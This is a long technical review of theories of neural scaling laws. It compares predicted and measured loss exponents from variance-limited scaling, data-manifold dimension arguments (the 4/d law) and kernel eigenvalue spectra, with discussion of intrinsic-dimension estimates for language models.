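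Averaging the outputs of 20 networks removed much of the excess loss, as the theory predicts. Networks that changed their internal features more during training reached the onset later. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues saw qualitatively similar behaviour in wide convolutional networks on CIFAR images.

Other work shows that the exponent is not always one, even in solvable models. Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, note that networks approach their infinite-width behaviour as 1/w early in training but as w^(−c) late in training, where c depends on the architecture and the task. They reproduce this change in a solvable model. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan find random-feature models in which the gap between finite and infinite width shrinks with an exponent other than one, because the random weights are larger in some directions than in others.

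Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, tried to follow the original experiments closely but found exponents of about 0.5 instead of one. The exponents were similar for width and data and across datasets, as the theory predicts. To test width, they trained networks with three or four layers on 100 images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) or CIFAR-10. To test data, they used four-layer networks with 8 units per layer.

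The researchers suggest that differences in learning rate and initialisation might explain this. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, whereas the original tests used plain gradient descent. They trained each network until its test loss reached a minimum, which took 400 to 1,000 passes through the data. Their networks may already have entered the late phase that Bordelon and colleagues describe, but that would explain only the width result. An exponent of one is well supported under the original conditions, but it can't be assumed for every small network or small dataset until someone isolates the cause.

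Nikolaou and colleagues also examined the networks' neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. They tracked the kernel's effective rank, roughly the number of eigenvectors that play a substantial part in learning. The rank rose as networks became wider, but fell as a small network received more data. The loss curves had nearly the same exponent in both cases, even though the rank changed in opposite directions. A matching exponent is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

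### Changing the labels, the inputs and the network's shape

Bahri and colleagues also tested what the resolution-limited data exponent depends on. They used Wide ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks.

In one experiment, the researchers merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into different numbers of broader categories, leaving the images unchanged. The number of categories affected how well the network performed but had no visible effect on the exponent. In another experiment, they added random noise to the images of CIFAR-10 without changing the labels, and this strongly affected the exponent.

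Bahri and colleagues took these results to suggest that networks mainly learn the structure of the inputs, largely independently of the classification task. The results fit a theory based on the dimension of the data, because merging classes doesn't change the images, while noise moves each image in every possible direction and so raises the dimension at small scales.

The label experiment shows that one way of coarsening the labels leaves the exponent unchanged, but it doesn't show that the exponent would stay the same for labels that vary much more smoothly, or much more erratically, across the same images. A broad category such as "vehicles" is a union of the original classes, so the network had to learn many of the boundaries between categories anyway. In the same paper, models with fixed features had clearly different exponents for real and artificial labels on the same inputs.

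The last of these experiments varied the network's shape on CIFAR-10. Changing the depth from 10 to 40 layers had a fairly mild effect on the data exponent. Width mattered more, with the exponent rising up to a certain width and then staying about the same.

The two kinds of scaling offer a natural explanation. The resolution-limited exponent describes a network so large that only data limit it. A narrower network's loss stops falling sooner because of the network's size, which flattens the curve and makes the fitted exponent too small. On this reading, theory should be compared with the exponent's plateau at large width, because exponents from narrower networks mix the effects of data and network size.

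### Does exponent one apply to language models?

Published data exponents for language models are far below one, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) concludes that an exponent of one is not the relevant case for language modelling. In that paper's solvable model, the data exponent cannot exceed one even for a very simple target, because the remaining error in patterns the model has already learned falls as 1/D.

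The published exponents don't refute the variance-limited prediction, because they come from fits across many combinations of N and D. A fairer test would hold N fixed and let D grow far beyond it. Language models easily meet that condition, since compute-optimal models train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter.

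Barkeshli and colleagues come close to such a test by fitting each model size separately. Their data exponents are well below one, at about 0.3 to 0.6 on the Chinchilla runs and 0.51 on average in two-layer models, so the gap closes much more slowly than the theory implies.

A likely reason is that the derivation assumes training on each dataset has converged, so that a larger D only reduces sampling noise. In single-pass training, D also sets the number of training steps, so much of the remaining gap may come from unfinished training, for which the sampling argument gives no exponent.

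The fitted formulas can't settle the question if they have an answer built in. Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula is

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where N_c and D_c are fitted constants. With N fixed and D very large, the second term is small, and expanding the bracket gives the infinite-data loss plus a constant divided by D. The exponent is one whatever the measurements say. The Chinchilla formula builds in a different assumption, that the data exponent is the same whichever resource is the bottleneck.

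The coupled formula is more informative here. Its fits imply that, at fixed N, the gap closes with an exponent of about 0.65 on the new grid and 0.39 on Farseer. Both are larger than the corresponding exponents for unlimited parameters, 0.20 and 0.16, as the distinction between the two kinds of scaling suggests. Neither 0.65 nor 0.39 is close to one, but the fits are uncertain and few runs lie deep in the region where N is the only bottleneck.

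The prediction for width is harder to apply, because it requires the width to be much larger than D. The original tests used up to 11,585 units and 100 images. The language model Mistral-7B has feed-forward layers 14,336 units wide, according to Nikolaou and colleagues, but such models are trained on trillions of tokens.

Nikolaou and colleagues raise the possibility that language models are wide enough to behave like fixed kernels. In their experiments, feature learning began to fade at widths of about 500 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and current language models are more than ten times wider. However, the experiments used only 100 training images, and they say that these widths do not carry over directly to transformers and that feature learning might persist to greater widths on large datasets. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that a language model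 trained on vastly more data has stopped learning features.

Two studies of large pretrained models report exponents near one for model size. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fits exponents of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data in MIST, a family of models pretrained on molecules. The paper interprets the parameter exponent as variance-limited scaling and as a sign that the networks are wide enough to act like random-feature models. This inference is weak because a single exponent can't establish that the models behave this way. For an ordinary deep network, the theory predicts an exponent of one in width, which is about one half in parameters, so an exponent of one in parameters fits the theory only if the models do act like random-feature models.

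Kim and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test in language. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, letting each model see the data many times. With standard settings, the largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, because it overfitted. The researchers then tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay separately for each size. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, and the best values for the largest models were about 30 times the usual one. The loss now fell smoothly with size, and the fit, with N in billions, was

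L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The exponent is about three times the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for parameters. This supports the general idea that a model's size has a different exponent when data are the bottleneck. The measurement is imprecise because the fit has three constants and only four points. The fitted gap to the floor shrinks from about 0.35 for the smallest model to 0.035 for the largest, but the estimated floor varied by up to 0.02 between random seeds. Moving the floor by 0.02 in either direction changes the slope between the smallest and largest models to about 0.85 or 1.4. As with MIST, the exponent is for parameter count, so it is about double the prediction for a network of fixed depth.

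In the same study, Kim and colleagues also varied the number of models instead of their size. They trained several 300-million-parameter models from different random starts and averaged their outputs. The loss approached its floor at a rate close to 1/K, where K is the number of models. The variance argument predicts a rate of 1/K because averaging K independent models divides the variance between them by K. This exponent needs no conversion from width to parameters.

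The height of that floor is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the simple picture, averaging many finite networks and widening a single network both remove the randomness of the starting weights, so both should lead to about the same loss. Instead, the averaged small models approached a loss of 3.34, and 3.27 after further tuning, compared with 3.43 for ever larger single models. Three of the small models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work in which separately trained networks learn different useful features of the same data. If that happens here, making one language model larger does not simply average away the differences between random starts, and the argument for exponent one in width leaves out part of what limits the model.

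## Exponents from the dimension of the data

The best-known way to calculate a resolution-limited exponent needs only the intrinsic dimension d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, worked out the exponent for parameters, and a year later both joined Bahri, Dyer and Lee in extending the method to data. They estimate both exponents as 4/d.

The argument starts from the idea that the inputs lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that may have many dimensions.

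### Cutting the space into cells

Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a model has to reproduce some function on it. The model cuts the cube into N equal cells and spends one parameter on each. If the cells have width s, there are s^(−d) of them, so

s = N^(−1/d)

The simplest fit uses one constant value per cell. If the function is Lipschitz, meaning its steepness has an upper limit, the error within a cell is at most proportional to s. The squared error is then at most proportional to s², or N^(−2/d).

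A fit that can slope within each cell does better. If the function is smooth, the fit can match both its value and its slope, and only the curvature is left over. The error is then proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, which gives

L(N) ∝ N^(−4/d)

Each cell now needs d + 1 numbers instead of one, but this changes only the coefficient.

Sharma and Kaplan apply the second rate to neural networks because the common ReLU activation function makes a network's output piecewise linear. A ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than parameters, but the pieces can't all vary independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take N as the effective number of pieces.

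When the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, the excess of the cross-entropy over the entropy of the data, E, grows as the square of the difference between them. The cross-entropy therefore also approaches its floor, E, with exponent 4/d.

With d = 8, the exponent is 0.5. Halving the cell width takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16. With d = 53, the exponent is 0.075, and the same halving takes about 9 quadrillion times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan use this to explain why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. A loss curve should stay smooth while the resolution changes by a factor of about two, which in high dimensions corresponds to an enormous increase in parameters.

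High dimensions also create a problem for the derivation. It keeps only the leading term of the error, which is safe when cells are tiny, but at d = 53 the cells stay large. With one cell per parameter, their width falls only from 0.88 of the width of the space for Kaplan and colleagues' smallest language model to 0.67 for their largest.

### From cells to training examples

For scaling with dataset size D, Bahri and colleagues replace the cell width with the distance r from a test input to the nearest training example. On a d-dimensional manifold, r is typically proportional to D^(−1/d).

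Their first theorem assumes that the network gives exactly the right answer on every training example, and that the network, the target function and the loss are all Lipschitz. Call the limits on their steepness K_f, K_F and K_L. The network and the target agree at the nearest training example. Between there and the test input, the network's output changes by at most K_f·r and the target by at most K_F·r. The loss at the test input is therefore at most

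K_L(K_f + K_F)·r

and averaging over test inputs gives a bound proportional to D^(−1/d). The second theorem gives the bound N^(−1/d) for parameters. It uses the same proof, but assumes that the network matches the target at N random points.

These bounds are pessimistic because they let the loss rise in proportion to r. A smooth loss is flat at its minimum, so it starts to rise more slowly than that. Bahri and colleagues expand the loss in powers of r around the nearest training example. The constant term is zero because the network is right there, and the linear term is zero because the loss is at its minimum. The first remaining term has some order n of at least 2, so

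L(D) ∝ D^(−n/d)

If the network is an accurate piecewise linear fit, its error grows as r² and the squared error as r⁴, so n is generically at least 4. At d = 8, the theorem guarantees an exponent of only 0.125, while the estimate is 0.5.

The 4/d law therefore depends on four assumptions: the data have a single dimension, the target is smooth and varies in a generic way, the network matches the target on its training data, and the loss falls at the slowest rate the argument allows.

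Matching the target is realistic when the training answers contain no noise, but much less so for language, where a training text shows one continuation of each context and not the probabilities of all possible ones. A model that fitted every training token perfectly would have memorised noise, and a model trained on its data only once doesn't come close to fitting the tokens that well.

### Measuring the dimension

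To test the law, researchers need a value of d that doesn't come from the loss curve. Sharma and Kaplan estimate it from a trained network's activations (the numbers its units produce for each input), usually those in the last hidden layer. They argue that the relevant manifold contains only the features needed for the task, so d depends on the task as well as the data, and possibly on the network.

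Their main method, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points have roughly uniform density nearby, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d. It follows that the share of points for which the ratio of the two distances exceeds μ is

μ^(−d)

On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, about one in a thousand do. Researchers compute the ratio of these two distances for every point and find the dimension d that best fits the distribution of ratios. A related method, maximum likelihood estimation, uses more neighbours and picks the d that makes their distances most probable. A third method, GRIDE, compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th.

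All three are less reliable in high dimensions, where neighbours are nearly equidistant. At d = 90, the median ratio is only 1.008, so slightly uneven density can change the estimate a lot. Sharma and Kaplan tested TwoNN and maximum likelihood on artificial data with 2 to 128 dimensions. TwoNN was fairly accurate up to about 20, but above that both methods usually underestimated the dimension. One cause is that points near the edge of a cube have fewer neighbours. On a torus, which has no edges, the estimates stayed reasonable up to about 100 dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

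### Networks trained on known functions

In teacher-student experiments, Sharma and Kaplan used random teacher networks and varied the number of active inputs from 2 to 19. They trained students of different sizes on unlimited fresh examples, so that only size limited the students' performance. The dimension estimated from the students' activations was close to 4/α_N for both cross-entropy and squared error.

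A further experiment used the error raised to a power p as the loss. For this loss, the cell argument predicts an exponent of 2p/d, which matched the measurements. This is stronger evidence than a single match to 4/d because it tests the derivation of the 4.

The exponent matched 4/d less closely when d was the number of active inputs instead of the estimated dimension. It was then about 5.5/d. Sharma and Kaplan think this is partly because random teachers often compute rather simple functions. When they chose the most nonlinear of 5,000 teachers, the constant fell to about 4.6. The estimator may also have underestimated the dimension, in which case part of the agreement with 4 is due to measurement error.

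Bahri and colleagues ran the matching experiment for data, using teachers with 2 to 9 inputs and students twice as wide as their teachers. The exponent closely followed 4/d, with d set to the number of inputs.

### Targets that are simpler than their dimension suggests

A generic function depends on all d directions together. Many functions don't, and a network may learn them faster than 4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan trained students on the summed outputs of two teachers with separate inputs, one with three inputs and one with six. The estimated dimension of the combined data was roughly the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but the exponent matched that of the six-input teacher alone. Adding together two or three teachers with three inputs each left the exponent near its value for a single such teacher. A student can learn the parts in separate sub-networks, so the hardest part sets the exponent.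 Sharma and Kaplan had predicted this result, which means 4/d is at best a lower limit on the exponent unless the target is generic.

Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Precision Machine Learning*, found larger departures from the predicted exponent when fitting formulas from physics. They compared ReLU networks with simplex interpolation, a classical method that joins neighbouring data points with flat facets. The squared error of simplex interpolation fell as N^(−4/d), as the cell argument predicts. The networks did better on problems with many inputs, where their squared error usually fell at first as N^(−2), as if d were 2.

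Michaud and colleagues' explanation is that formulas combine operations, such as addition and multiplication, that take at most two numbers each. A network that learns each operation separately and combines them does not have to cover the full input space. For a formula with eight inputs, the exponent could then be 2 instead of 0.5. Networks built to mirror a formula's structure scaled much like ordinary ones, which supports this explanation, though Michaud and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

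On problems with one or two inputs, the networks did worse than the classical method. With one input, training must have been the cause, because a ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable. Measured exponents can therefore fall on either side of 4/d.

### Images

The best image result for the law comes from CIFAR-10, on which Sharma and Kaplan trained small convolutional networks with about 5,000 to 70,000 parameters. 4/α_N matched the estimated dimension quite well, but even the smallest networks overfitted, so the size of the error in α_N is unclear. On three other image datasets, the loss curves were less clearly power laws. Separate published results for stronger CIFAR-10 networks give an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8, which again fits 4/d.

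Bahri and colleagues compared 4/α_D, where α_D is the data exponent, with the estimated dimension on standard image datasets, using two kinds of network, and found a less clear link.

One possible reason is that image datasets don't have a single dimension. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds with different estimated dimensions. If each class followed its own 4/d law, the total loss would be a sum of power laws. Classes with d = 8 would have an exponent of 0.5, and classes with d = 20 would have an exponent of 0.2. The slower-decaying term would dominate in large networks, so the overall exponent would fall as N grows.

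### GPT-2 and the effect of the irreducible loss

Language was the hardest test. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted an exponent of 0.076, which implies a dimension of 4/0.076, or about 53. Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activations of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, at the last token of each of 10,000 texts. They estimated that the final-layer activations had a dimension of at least 90.

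A dimension of 90 gives 4/d = 0.044, so the measured exponent is well above the lower limit. Sharma and Kaplan suggest several possible reasons, including special structure in the data and the way transformers add the outputs of successive layers. The first attention layer had a dimension of 50 to 80, which would have matched the exponent, but they chose not to use it because the next-token prediction depends on much more than that layer's activations at one position.

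They also estimated the dimension from the 1,024 tokens of a single passage and got only about 7. They concluded that a single dimension may not describe the data well.

The refit of the Chinchilla data, which allows for the irreducible loss E, gives a parameter exponent of about 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.37, both of which imply a dimension of about 11. The measured dimension of 90 is about eight times that, whereas it was less than twice the dimension implied in the earlier comparison. The lower limit of 0.044 on the exponent still holds, but it gives almost no guidance. Halving the reducible loss would take about six million times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.044, but only about seven times as many with an exponent of 0.35.

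The numerator in the law is also uncertain. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d instead of 4/d and gets a dimension of about 5.7 from the Chinchilla exponent. It attributes the higher dimension implied by Kaplan's exponent to under-trained large models, although leaving out E explains much of that difference.

### A theory for transformers

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved bounds for transformers and then compared them with language models. Their target function changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power β, where β is at most 1. A value of 1 is the Lipschitz case, and smaller values allow rougher functions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the squared error is at most

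N^(−2β/d) + N/D

The first term is the cell argument with constant pieces. The second is the statistical cost of estimating N parameters from D examples. With unlimited data only the first term is left, so α_N = 2β/d. For the data exponent, they let the network grow with the data so that the two terms stay equal, which gives

α_D = 2β/(2β + d)

They set β to 1 for language, which gives α_N = 2/d and α_D = 2/(2 + d). The constant is 2 instead of 4 because they assume a less smooth target. The smoothness of the real target for language is unknown, and they say a better estimate of it would probably improve their predictions.

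To test the data exponent, Havrilla and Liao trained models with 125 million parameters on web text (OpenWebText), database code (SQL) and simple synthetic stories (Tiny Stories), varying the amount of data over three orders of magnitude. They estimated the dimension d by maximum likelihood with 20 neighbours, using final-layer activations at 32 random tokens per document. The estimate for web text was about 16, which predicts an exponent of 0.11.

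The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured exponents, which were between 0.1 and 0.15. The predicted order of the datasets was also correct, with Tiny Stories having the largest exponent and web text the smallest. For the same value of d, 4/d would have given about 0.26. Predictions of the parameter exponent for GPT-2 and the Pythia models were less accurate.

The measured exponents behind this apparent success for the theory are probably too small, because they are slopes of straight lines fitted to the total loss, with no allowance for E. Under the same formula, data exponents fitted with E imply dimensions far below 16. The refit's 0.37 gives d ≈ 3.5, and the 0.51 that Barkeshli and colleagues measured in two-layer models gives d ≈ 1.9.

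The formulas also imply a relation that doesn't involve d at all:

α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N)

The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent. Havrilla and Liao checked this against the original Chinchilla values, where α_N = 0.34 predicts α_D = 0.25 and the published value was 0.28. With the refit values, the prediction is 0.26 and the measured value is 0.37, so the agreement is much weaker. The data exponent was larger than the parameter exponent in Kaplan's fits and in the two-layer models with standard parameterisation.

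None of this contradicts the theorems, which allow the loss to fall faster than the bound. They also assume squared error and noiseless answers, and Havrilla and Liao leave cross-entropy to future work. The inputs in the proof are points on a manifold, not texts, and the transformer receives each point's coordinates as a sequence. Cagnetta and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no earlier theory could quantitatively predict these exponents for a modern language model trained on natural text, and that seems right for the reducible loss.

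### How many dimensions text has

Later measurements have not agreed on a value. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimates dimensions of about 5 to 38 in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 components, and finds no clear dependence on model size. The table shows what the different estimates imply.

| Measurement | Estimated d | 4/d | 2/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, last tokens of different texts | 90 or more | 0.044 or less | 0.022 or less |
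| GPT-2 small, tokens of one passage | About 7 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 125-million-parameter model, web text | About 16 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Models of various sizes, 2025 | 5 to 38 | 0.11 to 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.40 |

These predictions cover the whole range of published exponents for language models and extend beyond it, so someone who already knows the exponent can find a dimension that matches.

Estimates also depend on how researchers choose the sample. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, recorded activations for 10,000 text excerpts, each ending in a noun. They varied the number of different nouns from 1, used in every excerpt, to 10,000, each used once.

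Activations for the same noun tend to lie close together. If each noun appears 100 times and the estimator uses 16 neighbours, nearly all of them are the same noun in other contexts, so the estimate describes how one word's meaning varies with context. If the estimator uses 512 neighbours, most are other nouns, and the estimate describes the spread of the vocabulary. As expected from these counts, the estimates in all eight models tested began to change when the number of neighbours reached the number of appearances per noun.

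The choice can reverse a conclusion. In ordinary text, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but when Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind and 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

The dimension estimates of 90 and 16 came from models of nearly the same size but used different texts, sampling and numbers of neighbours, so they needn't contradict each other. In the 4/d law, d is the dimension at the scale of the cells into which a network divides its inputs, and these cells shrink as the network grows. None of these studies matches the scale of its estimate to the size of the cells.

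### Whether tokens can lie on a manifold

A more basic objection is that text consists of discrete tokens. One photograph can be changed continuously into another through intermediate images, but there are no intermediate tokens between "cat" and "car". Barkeshli and colleagues say that token sequences have "no obvious data manifold", so this explanation seems not to apply to text.

The usual reply is that the manifold lies in the network's learned representations. A language model turns each context into a list of numbers, and contexts with similar continuations can end up close together. Sharma and Kaplan define the data manifold this way from the start, and Havrilla and Liao estimate its dimension from activations because they can't measure the dimension of text directly.

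Schulte and Rügamer point out that, strictly speaking, this doesn't remove the problem. There are only finitely many token sequences up to a given length, so a network maps them to finitely many points in every layer. A finite set of points has dimension zero, which would make 4/d infinite.

The strict definition of dimension concerns arbitrarily small distances, which no language model can distinguish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens, so a set of contexts can look like a continuous surface at every distance that matters in practice. This answers the objection about discreteness only if the dimension stays about the same over those distances, and the estimates of 7 within a passage and 90 across texts suggest that it doesn't.

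The random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues studied are a harder case for the manifold explanation. The next step depends only on the current node, and the links between nodes are random, so a network can't learn where one node leads by interpolating smoothly from others. The loss still fell with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A defender of the 4/d law would have to show that the trained networks arrange the nodes on a manifold of about four or five dimensions. Even then, the network would have created that manifold, and the theory would still have to explain its dimension.

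The estimates may also not measure dimension at all. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next in networks whose layers are Lipschitz, which they argue covers nearly all common designs. But the standard estimates rise through the early layers of both image and language models, so they can't be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

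In three language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the dimension estimates rose and fell with the entropy of the representations' eigenvalues. This entropy is high when the activations vary about equally in many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mainly reflect how evenly the variation is spread. If so, a measured "dimension" is an indirect summary of the eigenvalue spectrum, and a theory could use the spectrum itself.

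## Exponents from the spectrum of a kernel

Bahri and colleagues use a teacher-student model to derive the exponent of a linear model's loss from the exponent of its kernel's eigenvalues. The teacher-student model makes no assumption about the dimension of the data.

### Counting directions

The teacher's output is a weighted sum of S features of the input. Its weights are random and independent, each with variance 1/S. The student's output is a weighted sum of N features, each a fixed combination of the teacher's features. The student starts with its weights at zero and trains on D noiseless examples until its squared error is as small as possible.

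Across the inputs, the features vary more along some directions than along others. The eigenvalue λ_i measures the variation along the i-th direction, counting from the largest. Bahri and colleagues assume that

λ_i = i^(−(1+α_K))

where α_K is the spectral exponent. It has to be positive, or the total variation would be infinite.

The teacher's random weights have no preferred direction, so direction i contributes to the target in proportion to λ_i. A student that misses this direction has an extra squared error proportional to λ_i.

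Suppose the student has all the features but only D examples. Each example gives one equation for the unknown weights, so D examples can determine the target along at most D directions. In the best case these are the D largest, and the loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues:

L(D) ∝ Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+α_K)) ≈ D^(−α_K)/α_K

The paper prints the coefficient as α_K, but the integral gives 1/α_K. The exponent is the same either way.

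With α_K = 0.5, the sum is about 2/√D, which is 0.2 at D = 100 and 0.02 at D = 10,000. All the eigenvalues add up to about 2.6, so the unlearned share falls from 8% to 0.8%. With α_K = 0.1, the same hundredfold increase in data reduces the unlearned share only from 60% to 38%, because most of the variation lies in a long tail of small eigenvalues.

### What the replica calculation adds

Randomly chosen examples don't pick out the D largest directions exactly. They determine a share p_i of each direction, between 0 and 1, and these shares add up to D. The loss is then proportional to

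Σ λ_i (1 − p_i)

This sum is smallest when the first D shares are 1 and the rest are 0. The estimate above is therefore a lower limit on the loss, and the exponent can't be larger than α_K. We still have to show that the loss from random examples is within a constant factor of this limit.

Bahri and colleagues do this with a formula that earlier researchers had obtained by the replica method. For a random teacher, the formula is equivalent to

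p_i = λ_i/(λ_i + τ)

where τ takes whatever value makes the shares add up to D. The student learns directions with eigenvalues far above τ almost completely and those far below it hardly at all. For power-law eigenvalues, τ falls at the same rate as the D-th eigenvalue. The cutoff is therefore gradual, but it still occurs at a rank proportional to D, and the loss still falls as D^(−α_K).

With 100 examples and α_K = 0.5, the student learns about 89% of the tenth direction, 21% of the hundredth and less than 1% of the thousandth. The loss is about 0.37, compared with 0.2 for a sharp cutoff, and at 10,000 examples it is about 0.038, compared with 0.02. The gradual cutoff nearly doubles the coefficient but leaves the exponent unchanged.

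The doubtful step is the replica method. It calculates the average of a logarithm by averaging products of n copies of the system for whole-number n, then letting n shrink to zero as if it were continuous. A formula known only at whole numbers can often be extended to zero in more than one way, and the method assumes that the extension used is the right one. Bahri and colleagues then replace sums with integrals and keep only the leading terms for large D. These approximations are less of a concern.

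Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) derived the same formula without replicas in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. They assumed Gaussian data and summed a series using diagrams from theoretical physics. They also point out that a classic result about random matrices gives the central quantity. There is therefore little reason to doubt the formula for Gaussian features, but it is an approximation for features of real images, and experiments are needed to measure its accuracy there.

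### Why parameters and data have the same exponent

Now suppose that data are unlimited and the student has only N features. Imagine a huge table with a row for every possible input and a column for every teacher feature. A student with limited data sees D random rows. One with limited parameters has N columns, or N random mixtures of them. The formulas for the two losses have the same form with rows and columns exchanged, and the table has the same nonzero eigenvalues whether one compares its rows or its columns. The loss therefore falls as N^(−α_K), and

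α_N = α_D = α_K

Bahri and colleagues call this relation a duality. They calculate only the data exponent and use the duality to get the parameter exponent.

The duality holds only if the rest of the set-up treats examples and features alike. Noise in the training answers breaks it, because each example has its own noise and features have none. Maloney and colleagues calculated the effect for noise of variance σ² and an unregularised student. When features are plentiful, the student fits the noise in every example, which adds about α_K·σ²/2 to the loss while D is far below the total number of directions in the data. This term grows without limit as D approaches that number, and falls only after D passes it. When data are unlimited, the noise averages out and the loss keeps falling as N grows.

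The set-up assumes that the target is a random combination of all the features, and other targets can have different exponents. It also assumes that training has finished. Bordelon and colleagues include training time as a further resource and find that, to make the best use of compute, training steps should grow faster than parameters.

In a random-feature model, N is both the number of features and the number of trained parameters. Maloney and colleagues explain that the same is true of a very wide network with every layer trained, where each parameter's feature is the rate at which the output changes with that parameter.

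### From smoothness and dimension to eigenvalues

The spectrum also offers another route to exponents proportional to 1/d. If a kernel has t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional space, its n-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times

n^(−(1+t/d))

Bahri and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite sides are joined. A kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs is a sum of waves on the torus, and the strength of each wave is an eigenvalue. If the kernel has t derivatives, its rapidly varying waves must be weak, with strength at most about f^(−(d+t)) at frequency f. There are about f^d waves with frequencies up to f, so a wave of frequency f has rank n ≈ f^d. Substituting n^(1/d) for f gives a bound of about n^(−(1+t/d)) on the nth eigenvalue.

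It follows that α_K is at least t/d. It equals t/d only if the eigenvalues fall as slowly as the bound allows, which Bahri and colleagues assume is true of generic kernels. The assumption fails for some popular kernels, including the Gaussian, which has derivatives of every order and so satisfies the bound for every t. On a space of fixed dimension, the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues therefore fall faster than any power law, so α_K has no finite value.

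Even when the assumption holds, the exponent depends on the kernel as well as the dimension. On data with d = 8, a kernel with t = 1 would have an exponent of 0.125 and one with t = 4 an exponent of 0.5. The second value agrees with the 4/d law. In the cell argument, the 4 comes from the error of a piecewise linear fit to a curved target, but here it would have to come from the smoothness of the kernel, which depends on the network's architecture.

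### Tests on images

Bahri and colleagues tested the relation between the three exponents on MNIST. They took features from randomly initialised ReLU networks and shrank the images by different amounts to vary the data. The eigenvalues approximately followed power laws, and the measured exponents for data and parameters were both close to α_K, as predicted.

This is a good test of the derivation because the researchers measured the spectrum separately from the two loss curves. It is weaker evidence about real tasks, because the targets came from a random linear teacher and the images affected the result only through their spectrum.

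Their experiment with frozen EfficientNet-B5 features also tested the duality on the real labels of CIFAR-10. The loss fell along nearly the same curve whether the number of features or the number of examples grew, under both weak and optimal regularisation. The duality can therefore hold for real labels and learned features, as long as those features stay frozen. The experiment did not test whether α_K gives the right exponent.

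Some evidence also comes from networks in which every layer is trained. *Spectral Reach*, a 2026 paper, introduces a measure of which eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel are driving the fall in loss at a given moment. During training, learning moved from the largest eigenvalues into the tail, and larger models reached further into the tail than smaller ones. One would expect this result from the linear model, although the result doesn't by itself give the value of an exponent.

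### A model in which the spectrum ends

Bahri and colleagues assume that the power law in the eigenvalues continues forever, whereas Maloney and colleagues end it after M eigenvalues. Each of their inputs has M hidden components, and the variance of the i-th is proportional to i^(−(1+α_K)). The correct answer depends on all M components, but the student model receives only N random mixtures of them. Maloney and colleagues then solved for the loss with N, D and M all large but finite.

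With no noise and no regularisation, the loss for N below D is

L(N, D) ∝ Δ(N)/(1 − N/D)

For N above D, the two are exchanged. Δ(N) is the variance that N features miss, and it falls as N^(−α_K) while N is far below M. The denominator produces a peak at N = D, like the one in ordinary regression. The right amount of regularisation removes this peak. In simulations with N and D below M, the loss then closely followed

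L(N, D) = L₀ · [(1/N + 1/D)^α_K − (1/M)^α_K]

where L₀ is a constant. Maloney and colleagues derived the first formula but chose the second because it fitted their simulations.

When M is very large, the last term is negligible and the formula reduces to Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula with equal exponents. Suppose α_K is 0.5 and N and D are both 10,000. Doubling either one cuts the loss by 13%. Doubling both cuts it by 29%, the same reduction as making N infinite while D stays at 10,000. Increasing N and D in proportion is most efficient.

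This formula is also a special case of the coupled formula in *Skaling*, with both exponents inside the bracket equal to 1 and the outer power k equal to α_K. The fits to language models gave k = 0.41 and 0.31, but the inner exponents were only about 0.3 to 0.7. The linear model therefore couples parameters and data in roughly the right way, but its loss approaches the limit too quickly as one resource grows with the other fixed.

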